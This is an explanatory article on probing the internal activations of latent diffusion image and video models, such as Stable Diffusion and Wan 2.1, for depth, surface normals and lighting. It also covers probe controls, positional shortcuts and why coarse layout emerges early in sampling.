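# What the Internal Activations of Latent Diffusion Models Reveal About Scene Geometry and Lighting

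## How a latent diffusion model makes an image and how its activations are read

A latent diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It works on a compressed code of the picture, called the latent, and a separate network turns the finished latent into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which is the basis of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Nearly all large image and video generators now work in a latent space, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

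Latent diffusion models usually learn from captioned pictures, without depth maps or labels showing where the light comes from. Yet the images they generate tend to look like photographs of solid places, with floors that recede and near objects that cover far ones. One explanation, the "surface statistics" view, is that the model has only learned a very large number of regularities about which colours, textures and words go together, and that these are enough to produce convincing scenes. The "world model" view is that, while turning noise into a picture, the network computes how far away things are, and perhaps also how the light falls, and uses the result to produce the image. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked which view is right for Stable Diffusion v1, a question they took from a heated debate about language models.

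### From picture to latent and back

A colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. The variational autoencoder (VAE), the network that compresses and decompresses images, turns these into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The grid, called the latent, holds 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the photograph. It keeps the photograph's layout, and each position stands roughly for a block of 8 × 8 pixels.

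Rombach and colleagues train the VAE first and then leave it fixed. They reason that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that viewers can't perceive, and that a diffusion model working on raw pixels uses a lot of computation on that detail. If the VAE handles the fine detail, the diffusion model can work mainly on composition.

Training the generator begins by spoiling the latent with noise:

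z_t = √ā_t · z_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here z_0 is the clean latent, t is the noise level, and ε is a grid of the same shape as z_0 whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. ā_t is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t), where β_t is the variance of the noise added at level t. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used this formula on pixels, with 1,000 levels and β rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the weights at level 500 are already about 0.28 on the image and 0.96 on the noise, and by level 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006. (Stable Diffusion's schedule raises the square root of β in a straight line instead, which changes the details and little else.)

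The denoiser is the network that has to undo the damage. Each training step picks a picture, a level t and a noise grid ε, forms z_t, and gives the denoiser z_t, t and the caption y. The denoiser outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z_t, t, y), where θ stands for its weights, and training adjusts θ to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖². That is the entire objective, and neither depth nor light appears in it. (Rearranging the noising formula turns the noise estimate into a *predicted clean image*, an estimate of the average finished image compatible with z_t.)

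To make a new picture, the sampler starts from a latent of pure noise and applies the denoiser again and again. The update that Ho and colleagues use, written for latents, is

z_(t−1) = (z_t − β_t / √(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · n

so each step subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise, rescales, and adds back a little fresh noise n, of size σ_t. Faster samplers skip most of the 1,000 levels; Chen and colleagues use 15 steps. After the last one, the VAE's decoder turns the latent into a 512 × 512 picture in a single pass.

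At each step, text-to-image samplers commonly evaluate the denoiser both with the caption and with an empty one, then amplify the difference between the two estimates. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write this "classifier-free guidance" as ε_∅ + s · (ε_y − ε_∅), where ε_y is the estimate with the caption, ε_∅ is the estimate without it, and s is a number above 1. Each step therefore produces two sets of activations, and researchers have to choose which to read.

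### Inside the denoiser

Stable Diffusion v1 uses a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network with a U-shaped layout. The encoder half processes the latent at 64 × 64 positions, then at 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, generally with more numbers per position as the grid gets coarser. The bottleneck is at 8 × 8. The decoder half returns to 64 × 64, and at each resolution it also receives the encoder's output from that resolution directly, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. The VAE also has an encoder and a decoder, but "encoder side" and "decoder side" in a probing study normally refer to the U-Net.

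The numbers that a layer of the denoiser outputs at a given step are its activations. A convolution computes them from each position's immediate neighbourhood. A self-attention layer lets every position take in information from every other:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position's vector yields a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a key. Comparing a position's query with all the keys gives a set of weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Judging how far away a wall is takes context from the rest of the room, so these layers are a natural place to look for geometry. Cross-attention uses the same formula, with queries from the image positions but keys and values from the encoded caption, which allows a word like "car" to influence the picture.

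Chen and colleagues list 16 self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1. The last column here follows from the grid size.

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention layers | Grid | Numbers per position | Pixels per position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | 2 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 8 × 8 |
| Encoder | 2 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Encoder | 2 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 32 × 32 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 64 × 64 |
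| Decoder | 3 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 32 × 32 |
| Decoder | 3 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Decoder | 3 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 8 × 8 |

Each position in the bottleneck covers a 64 × 64 pixel block of the final image, so any depth map read from it will be coarse.

### Transformers and flow matching

Mainstream models used U-Nets until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a text-to-image model. Since then, diffusion transformers have largely replaced them. Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and passes the sequence through a stack of self-attention blocks. For a 256-pixel image, the latent is 32 × 32, and patches of 2 × 2 give 256 tokens. Their largest model has 28 blocks and represents each token with 1,152 numbers.

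A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck and keeps the same resolution throughout, so studies identify its layers by number instead of dividing them into an encoder and a decoder. It also has much less built-in spatial structure than a U-Net. Each token carries a code for its position, but the model has to learn all other spatial structure from data (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

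Stable Diffusion 3 also changed how text is handled. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, processes caption tokens and image tokens in one joint attention operation, with separate weights for each type of token. Information flows in both directions, so the caption's representation changes along with the image's.

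Many of the newer models are also trained differently, using flow matching. Esser and colleagues mix image and noise along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε with t between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the velocity v = ε − z_0, which points from the clean latent to the noise. The sampler follows this velocity in reverse, from noise to a clean latent. Since z_0 = z_t − t · v, a velocity estimate gives an estimate of the clean latent, as a noise estimate does. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat the noise-removal and flow formulations as descriptions of the same gradual change from a noise distribution to the data. In both, the network receives a partly noisy latent and has to estimate the clean one, so it makes sense to compare activations across the two.

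Papers number the steps differently. For Ho and colleagues, t = 1,000 is pure noise and sampling counts down. Chen and colleagues count sampling steps upwards, so their step 1 is the noisiest. Two papers even use opposite directions for the same model, FLUX.1, a flow-matching transformer from Black Forest Labs. *ConceptAttention* (2025) places the noise at t = 1, and Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, places it at t = 0. From here on, *early* steps are always the ones near pure noise and *late* steps the ones near the finished picture.

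### Intrinsic images

Vision researchers use the term *intrinsic images* for per-pixel maps of the properties of a scene. Four of them matter here.

Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface visible at a pixel. A single picture rarely determines absolute scale, since a model railway can look like a full-sized one, so studies often use relative depth or its inverse, which is larger for nearer surfaces. The surface normal is the direction in which the surface faces, given as three numbers. Normals depend on how depth changes from one pixel to the next, so they capture shape but not distance. For example, a wall facing the camera has the same normal at two metres and at twenty.

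Albedo is the surface's own colour, and shading is the light that falls on it, shadows included. To a first approximation,

image = albedo × shading

at every pixel. The approximation suits matte surfaces and fails for mirrors and glass. Even where it holds, one known quantity has to yield two unknown ones. A pixel of brightness 0.2 might be a pale wall in shade (0.8 × 0.25) or a dark wall in full light (0.2 × 1), and nothing in the pixel itself can settle which. Telling them apart takes evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

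### Linear probes and their controls

The standard tool for finding such maps inside a network is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set the method out for image classifiers, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The researcher freezes the network, runs inputs through it, records the activations of one layer, and fits a single linear map from those activations to a property of interest. The network itself never changes. For depth in a diffusion model, the form that Chen and colleagues use comes down to

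d̂ = Interp(W · a)

where a is the activation grid of one layer at one step, W is a list of weights, and Interp enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the picture. The same W applies at every position. For a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, the whole probe is 1,280 weights. Fitting chooses W to bring d̂ close to a depth label, and the score comes from pictures that played no part in the fitting.

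Researchers use a probe as weak as a linear one because the mere presence of information is a poor test. As Alain and Bengio point out, a network's layers cannot add information about the input; they can only rearrange it or lose it. A hexadecimal printout of a photograph of a lion contains the same information as the photograph, but a person reading it would not recognize the lion. A linear probe tests whether the network has put the property into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A powerful nonlinear probe might do the hard part of the vision problem itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network.

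In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can do by memorising. They used a language model and the task of labelling words by part of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did almost equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear probe could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and random scores *selectivity*. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

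Even a linear probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because high accuracy by itself doesn't show that the network learned anything in training. Alain and Bengio tested linear probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Probing therefore needs a control baseline, in which the same probe is applied where no learned representation should exist. Random labels suit individual words, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) finds it less clear how to extend them to other kinds of property. For depth maps, it is easier to apply the probe to a copy of the network with random weights. Another useful baseline is the score from guessing the average depth map every time, since in most photographs the ground near the bottom edge is close and whatever is at the top is far away.

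### Decodable and used

Even with a good control, a probe can show only that training made a property readable from the activations, not that the model uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because the researcher fits the probe after the network is trained and the probe's score doesn't depend on the network's own task.

Experiments show that probes can recover information a model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with the task because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from the models with roughly 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and did about as well on models trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Much of the information came from ready-made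 word vectors. When models started from random vectors instead and trained on ordinary text, accuracy fell to a little over 60%.

A layer can also affect a model's output even when a probe does poorly on its activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count shapes. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse at the same positions, but a swap could change the answer from 1 to 2.

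Showing that the model uses information a probe can decode requires changing activations while the model runs (an intervention) and measuring the effect on the output. The effect depends on which parts of the activations are changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (a network that finds features without labels) and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe depended on.

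Late in sampling, a diffusion model's latent is nearly the finished image, and any image of a room contains enough information for a good depth estimator to work out the room's relative depth. Depth that can be read at that stage could therefore be a by-product of an image the model has already settled by other means, which is compatible with the view that the model learns only surface statistics. Depth that a linear probe can read while the latent still looks like noise would be harder to explain this way, especially if changing it moved the furniture in the finished image. The same applies to lighting. There would be little reason to talk about a world model if a probe recovered no more from a trained network than from a random one, or if editing the supposed depth map left the furniture in place.

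## Probes trained on activations recorded during sampling

The most direct way to look for geometry in a latent diffusion model is to save its activations at every step as it generates images, then fit probes to them. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 in the founding study of the subject, and their design is still the standard for comparison. Their numbers describe Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early model that is small by current standards.

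### The first probes of Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, each with a different caption and starting latent, using 15 sampling steps per picture. The captions came from LAION-Aesthetics v2, a collection that the developers had also used to fine-tune the model.

Generated scenes have no physical depth to measure, so the labels had to come from other networks run on the finished images. MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single image, produced a map of relative inverse depth. TRACER, which finds the most prominent object in an image, produced a mask separating that object from its background. The study treats the mask as a coarse, two-level version of depth, partly because many generated images show a sharp subject against a blurred background.

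The researchers then removed pictures that had explicit sexual or violent content, were visibly corrupted (about a tenth of the set), had little or no depth, such as black-and-white comic art, or had no object that TRACER could find. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to fit the probes and 371 to test them.

Each of the 16 self-attention layers got its own probe at each of the 15 steps, which makes 240 probes for depth and 240 for the mask. They are very small. In a decoder layer with 16 × 16 positions, one picture's activations at one step come to 16 × 16 × 1,280 = 327,680 numbers. The depth probe's 1,280 weights turn them into a 16 × 16 depth map, which has to be enlarged 32 times in each direction to match the label. (The mask probe gives two scores per position, one for object and one for background, so it has 2,560 weights.)

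The 246 training pictures provide 62,976 positions for fitting those 1,280 weights. Neighbouring positions are far from independent, but the probe still has little capacity to memorise individual pictures. It uses the same weights at every position, so it could store a typical layout, with the floor near and the sky far, only if the activations themselves encoded position.

The score for the mask is the Dice coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals twice the area where the predicted and labelled masks overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. The score for depth is the root mean squared error (RMSE). The depth labels are relative, so an RMSE means little except in comparison with another RMSE.

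| Activations probed | Step | Mask (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Randomised denoiser, best score | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

At the last step, the trained network's depth error is about half the randomised network's. Most of the improvement comes in the first five steps. After that, the mask score hardly changes, while the depth error still falls a little.

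The early results are the surprising ones. In one example, a probe outlined the main object at step 2, when the decoded picture was still mostly noise. In another, a probe had the layout of a hotel room by step 5. Chen and colleagues also ran MiDaS on the partly denoised pictures of that room, and it failed until step 11. This comparison flatters the probes, since each of them was fitted to activations from its own step and MiDaS was built for clean images. It shows that the picture was illegible to an ordinary depth estimator, which is weaker than showing that the latent contained no depth information. (It must have contained some. Noise hides fine detail before it hides layout, and the denoiser has little else to work from apart from the caption.)

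The VAE comparison is more informative. Linear probes on the VAE's self-attention layer, which processed the same latents, recovered almost nothing at step 5. At step 15, with a clean latent, they found the object fairly well but still predicted depth badly, with an error of 0.84 against the denoiser's 0.47. The denoiser's activations therefore contain a linear depth map that the VAE's lack, so not every trained network produces one when it processes a finished picture.

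The randomised network is a less certain control than it looks, because the paper doesn't specify which latents it received. A network with random weights can't denoise, so if it ran its own sampling, its latent at step 15 would still be noise and no probe could do well. If it received the trained model's latents, the comparison is fair. The Dice score of 0.30 is also a low baseline. In a later experiment on changing the activations, Chen and colleagues shifted the masks by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, and the shifted masks still overlapped the originals with a median Dice of 0.46.

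### Attention layers and convolutions

Depth was easiest to read from the decoder. At the last step, the three decoder layers with 16 × 16 positions had errors of 0.474, 0.485 and 0.522. The two encoder layers of the same size had errors of 0.559 and 0.519, and the bottleneck, with only 8 × 8 positions, had an error of 0.594. Adding a penalty for abrupt changes in predicted depth, a common technique in depth estimation, increased the error at all six layers. At this resolution each position covers a large block of pixels, and neighbouring blocks often differ sharply in depth.

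In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues also probed the convolutional layers and got generally weaker results. They attribute this to the fact that estimating depth requires context from the whole picture, which only self-attention provides at every resolution. A 3 × 3 filter on the 64 × 64 grid covers 24 × 24 pixels, which might contain only a piece of wall. On the 8 × 8 grid, where the convolutional layers began to improve, the same filter covers 192 × 192 pixels, over a third of the picture's width.

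This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Most convolutions in the U-Net receive input that earlier attention layers have already mixed, so distant context can reach them indirectly. The result does show that the choice of layer matters, and that a study of convolutions alone would have found much less.

### An earlier, nonlinear reader

A few months earlier, *DAG* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2022) had predicted depth from the activations of diffusion models. Each of these models worked directly on pixels, without a VAE, and generated only bedrooms or only churches. The depth predictor was also more complex than a linear probe. For bedrooms, it was a three-layer neural network that took the combined activations of five decoder layers at each pixel. It also took the noise level as input, so that the same network could be used throughout sampling. The labels came from DPT, another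 depth estimator.

Kim and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 labelled images improved their probe only marginally. They trained it only on noise levels below 800 of 1,000, because its predictions at higher levels contained nothing useful. In Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, the image's weight at level 800 is about 0.04, so very little of the image remains in the input.

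To improve image quality, they used the depth probe to steer the sampler. At each step they predicted depth twice, once from five layers and once from a single layer, and treated the five-layer prediction as more reliable. They then adjusted the noisy image to bring the two predictions closer together. They also used a small diffusion model trained on depth maps to push the image towards one whose predicted depth looked realistic.

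They compared the depth maps of generated and real pictures using a standard distance between sets of images. With both nudges, this distance fell from 15.71 to 13.93 for bedrooms and from 17.69 to 17.31 for churches. The same distance computed on the bedroom pictures themselves worsened from 6.72 to 7.59. These results don't show that the model uses the depth information in its activations, because the nudge passes through the activations but is applied to the noisy image.

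The nonlinear reader is weaker evidence of what the network has learned than Chen and colleagues' probes. Hewitt and Liang showed how much a probe with even one hidden layer can do by itself, and Kim and colleagues did not test their reader on a randomised network for comparison. Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with depth being encoded in a form that the reader needed nonlinear computation to extract. Chen and colleagues showed that, at least in Stable Diffusion, a weighted sum over one layer's output is enough to recover depth.

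### Linear probes in a video model

In *DiffusionBrowser*, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the linear method to more properties and a newer kind of network. They probed Wan 2.1, an open video generator that uses a diffusion transformer with flow matching, in a version that has 30 blocks and takes 50 sampling steps. They generated 1,000 videos, 25 for each of 40 categories ranging from portraits to industrial machinery, and saved the activations. They took the labels from DiffusionRenderer, a network that estimates scene properties from video.

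Besides depth and surface normals, the labels covered base colour (albedo), roughness (how matte or glossy a surface is) and metallicity (how far it reflects light as metal does). For each property, the researchers fitted one linear layer per block and step. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the finished video's RGB values. These values include the lighting and all the surface detail, so the accuracy of the RGB probes measures how much of the finished picture the activations determine.

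The table gives the linear probes' peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of error. Higher values are better, and an increase of three points means about half the squared error.

| Property | Step 2 of 50 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RGB | 14.74 | 17.96 | 19.60 |
| Base colour | 13.88 | 15.51 | 15.97 |
| Depth | 14.52 | 15.52 | 15.69 |
| Normals | 18.92 | 19.54 | 19.82 |
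| Roughness | 15.56 | 15.75 | 15.71 |
| Metallicity | 10.98 | 11.22 | 11.25 |

Depth prediction makes nearly all of its gain by step 5 and then levels off, while RGB prediction keeps improving past step 10 and in deeper blocks. Hong and colleagues find that predictions of base colour, depth and normals level off between steps 5 and 15 of 50, and between blocks 10 and 20 of 30. Depth and normals become harder to predict in the last block, which suggests that the middle of the network holds the most geometry and that the final blocks shift towards appearance. *FantasyWorld* (2025) is consistent with the first point. It displays the main directions of variation in Wan 2.1's activations, and the spatial structure is clearer in deeper blocks even at a fixed step. Its video system uses the first 16 blocks, frozen, as input to a branch that predicts geometry.

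Geometry settles in the first fifth or third of sampling, and appearance takes longer. This order resembles the one in Stable Diffusion, despite the different architecture, training method and medium.

Among the linear probes, only the one for metallicity fails. Hong and colleagues also built a larger, nonlinear decoder, which at step 5 scores 16.42 on metallicity against the linear probe's 11.22, but its squared error is slightly worse (0.131 against 0.128). The two measures can disagree because the logarithmic score heavily rewards very accurate predictions on a few videos. It therefore remains open whether Wan 2.1 represents metallicity at all, even in a form that a linear probe can't read.

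The roughness probe's score barely changes from step 2 onwards. This could mean that roughness is fixed almost at once, or equally that the probe has learned to output a typical roughness map and extracts nothing about the particular video. Hong and colleagues report neither a randomised network nor the score from guessing the average map, and without one of these the flat curve is hard to interpret. The same doubt applies less strongly to depth, where the probe's squared error fell by only a quarter, from 0.044 at step 2 to 0.033 at step 10.

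### How far the labels can be trusted

Both studies score their probes against labels that another network estimated from the finished image. Random errors in those labels make a probe's score too low, because no probe could predict them. Systematic errors are more worrying because they can raise the score. For example, if the estimator falls back on a standard layout when an image is ambiguous, its labels are easy to predict, which would raise the score even if the activations encoded no geometry.

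For Wan 2.1 there is an extra complication, because DiffusionRenderer, the labelling network, is itself built on video diffusion models and may share biases with Wan that a more independent labeller wouldn't have. However, Hong and colleagues show examples where DiffusionRenderer got the geometry wrong and their nonlinear decoder, reading Wan's activations, produced something more plausible. If those examples are typical, the decoder does more than reproduce DiffusionRenderer's labels. But there are only a handful of examples, and they don't involve the linear probes.

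Chen and colleagues' average scores should be fairly stable, since they come from 371 test pictures. But the researchers had already filtered out nearly four in ten pictures, including corrupted ones and those without a clear subject, and the model's own geometry may well be at its worst in these. The scores therefore apply to reasonably successful, photograph-like pictures. They don't show whether a depth map is still readable when the model produces a room that doesn't make sense.

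### Position as a shortcut

The most serious alternative explanation is that a probe could score well by predicting the typical layout of a photograph, if the activations encode position in the image.

Stable Diffusion's activations contain information about their position in the image. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, added a little noise to 500 photographs and passed them through three versions of the model with an empty caption. They then fitted a linear probe to predict each activation's row and column. In the lower blocks of the U-Net, the probe was right over 90% of the time on new photographs. Guessing a row on a 16 × 16 grid would be right about 6% of the time.

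Depth was easiest to read in one of these blocks. Chen and colleagues' best layer, with an error of 0.474, is in the second decoder block, which Loos and Linhardt call up1 and list among the blocks with over 90% accuracy. A weighted sum of that layer's activations can easily include a term that treats things lower in the frame as nearer.

Comparison with a randomised network doesn't fully control for position. Loos and Linhardt describe the position signal as learned. If so, a randomised network has less of it, and part of the gap between 0.47 and 0.95 could come from position. Chen and colleagues didn't report the obvious control, a probe that receives only the row and column.

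Still, position is unlikely to explain most of their result. Rows and columns are the same at every step, so a probe that relied on them should have done about as well at step 1 as at step 5, but the scores rose steeply between those steps. This assumes that the position signal is just as strong at early steps, and Loos and Linhardt measured it only near the clean end. The predicted masks also followed people's limbs and the legs of chairs, which an average layout wouldn't contain. This argument is weaker for Wan 2.1, because its depth scores rise so little. Transformers are also given position information by design, so a probe could probably use that shortcut there too.

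Loos and Linhardt also found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, about a quarter of the photographs produced small patches, mostly 2 × 2 positions, with unusually large activations that didn't seem to reflect only the local content. These patches stood out in up1 and the block after it. Because a linear probe's output scales with its input, such a patch could create a false bump in the depth map. The measured errors may therefore make the network's representation of depth in the affected pictures look worse than it is.

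Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, eliminated the position shortcut by controlling where objects appear in the image. Each rendered scene contains a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves, its aim and zoom are adjusted to keep the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. Ding added noise to these renders, passed them through frozen models, averaged the activations in a small square on each sphere, and fitted a linear probe to predict the direction from which the camera views the pair. The activations come from noised renders rather than from sampling, but the test addresses the same worry.

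For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network without activations, using only simple measurements of the picture, such as the size of each sphere and the shape of its shadow. On camera positions similar to the training ones, the average error was 2.4° for this network and 2.1° for the probe on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so one couldn't tell from an ordinary test score whether a probe had found a learned representation or just a few measurements. On camera positions well outside the training range, the measurement network's error rose to 63.4°, where guessing gives 90°. The probe's error was 7.7° on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5° and 8.3° on the diffusion transformers PixArt-α and DiT-XL/2, and 22.3° on Stable Diffusion 3.

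This is good evidence that the activations contain more about the camera than position and a few obvious cues, but it has clear limits. With scanned household objects in place of spheres, the diffusion transformers' errors outside the range exceeded 90°, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better. Ding also points out that other image cues could produce the same pattern if they varied with viewing direction in the same way in every scene. The test also concerns viewing direction, not depth. Chen and colleagues' test pictures came from the same source as their training pictures, so simple image measurements might match their scores.

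### Newer image models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 have been available since 2024, but nobody appears to have repeated the simple experiment of fitting linear probes for depth or normals to activations saved during sampling from these models. Existing work comes close.

*Edit2Perceive* (2025) fine-tunes FLUX.1 to estimate depth, with an average relative error of 5.3% on a standard set of indoor photographs, and also obtains good surface normals. The result suggests that FLUX.1 is a good starting point for learning depth, but because fine-tuning changes the weights, it doesn't show how much was readable beforehand. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) leaves FLUX.1 and two other generators unchanged and trains small networks on their attention maps, but these networks predict the quality of the finished picture, not its depth. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026)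 has a similar aim. It also displays the main directions of variation in Stable Diffusion 2's activations, where the layout and the outlines of large objects appear 20% to 30% of the way through sampling. This matches the timing of the depth probes, although the displays show layout rather than depth.

The closest study of a recent image model is *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026), which uses a language model instead of a probe to read the activations. For each picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generates, a small convolutional network compresses the activations of one block from 1,024 tokens to 64. The language model receives these tokens in place of words, followed by a question about the finished picture. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 pictures, with a separate reader for each of steps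 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

The most informative questions are about details the caption doesn't specify. At step 6, the reader answered 66.6% of them correctly, compared with 35.9% without activations and 37.5% with activations from a different picture, so most of its advantage came from information specific to the picture being generated. A vision-language model given the decoded predicted clean image scored 43.5%. A language model given only the caption also did worse than the reader.

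When Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions by topic, they found that answers about object arrangement, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little between step 6 and step 21, while answers about texture, clothing, hair and colour improved a lot. They infer that layout, lighting and viewpoint settle early, which is consistent with the depth-probe results from older models.

The reader, however, has 197 million trained weights, compared with 1,280 in Chen and colleagues' linear depth probe, so its results can't show that anything is linearly readable. Much of the interpretation may happen inside the language model. A small improvement between steps can also mean that the answers were easy to guess from the start, as they may be when the question is whether a scene is bright or dim. The reader got more than a third of all answers right without any activations.

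## Why layout can be decoded before the image is visible

A probe can read a rough depth map from the denoiser's activations while the decoded picture is still mostly noise. This is partly expected, because noise destroys fine detail before coarse layout, and the denoiser has to estimate the rest of the image from what survives. Any good denoiser would therefore show part of this result, which makes it weaker evidence for a world model.

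### Noise drowns fine detail first

An image is a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave's frequency f is the number of full cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies make up broad regions, such as a floor against a wall, and high frequencies make up edges and texture. The power spectrum S(f) is the average squared strength of the waves at frequency f, and in photographs it falls steeply as f rises. Dieleman (*Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, 2024) fitted a curve proportional to 1/f^2.45 to the power spectrum of a set of photographs, and noted that the exponent is often close to 2.

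Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. The noising formula multiplies the image's power by ā and the noise's power by 1 − ā, so the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency f is

SNR(f) = ā · S(f) / (1 − ā)

If S(f) = 100/f², the signal exceeds the noise wherever f is below 10 · √(ā / (1 − ā)), which is about 3.3 at ā = 0.1, 10 at ā = 0.5 and 30 at ā = 0.9. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, ā passes these values at about levels 480, 260 and 100 of 1,000. So in the noisier half of the schedule, only waves with about three cycles or fewer are stronger than the noise. At three cycles, each light or dark band is a sixth of the picture's width, which is fine enough to show a bed against a wall but too coarse to show the bedposts.

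The recoverable signal falls off gradually around the crossing point. A filter that only rescales each frequency can recover a share SNR / (1 + SNR) of its power. At ā = 0.1, this share is 92% at f = 1, 50% at the crossing point and 10% at f = 10. *Spectrum Matching* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible denoiser does at least this well at every frequency. Such a denoiser can do better because it uses the whole noisy image, including relations between frequencies. The paper also reports that, in a trained model that works directly on pixels, frequencies below 0.1 cycles per pixel were only 3.2% of the total but accounted for 95% of the model's improvement over guessing the average image of the right class.

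*Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* made this argument in 2022, and *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) extends it to conclude that the coarse-to-fine order comes from the noising process. Noising erases high frequencies before low ones, and the denoiser learns to reverse it. This makes it hard to read much into early layout, because a network that had learned only surface statistics would also produce broad shapes first.

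### Latents are not pixels

Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on VAE latents rather than pixels, and a VAE could in principle scramble the frequencies. In *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026) measured the spectra of latents from two models. They fitted about 204/f^1.92 for FLUX.1, using 100,000 images, and about 219/f^2.42 for Wan 2.1, using 10,000 videos. The table gives the frequencies at which signal and noise are equal, calculated from these fits.

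| ā | Worked case, 100/f² | FLUX.1 latents | Wan 2.1 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 16 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 | 23 |

Both models use flow matching, where the three rows correspond to t = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The FLUX.1 latent of an image 1,024 pixels wide is 128 positions wide and can hold at most 64 cycles, so at ā = 0.1 less than a tenth of that frequency range is above the noise. The worked case is a fair guide to real latents.

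However, the spectrum of FLUX.1's latents is flatter than that of photographs. In *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025) found unusually strong high frequencies in the latents of FLUX-type autoencoders, especially when the latent had more numbers per position. They point out that if the spectrum were completely flat, noise would erase all frequencies at the same rate and there would be no coarse-to-fine order.

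A second problem is that low frequencies in the latent may not correspond to low frequencies in the picture. When Skorokhodov and colleagues removed high frequencies from the latent, the decoded picture deteriorated quickly, whereas removing the same frequencies from the pixels made little visible difference. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) reports a similar test on an autoencoder with 128 numbers per position. Low latent frequencies alone decoded to blurry pictures with only basic colour and layout, and the recognisable content depended on the high frequencies.

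This mostly supports the depth probe results, since layout survives. But that autoencoder uses many more numbers per position than Stable Diffusion's, which uses four, and a blurry layout in a decoded picture is still much less precise than a depth map.

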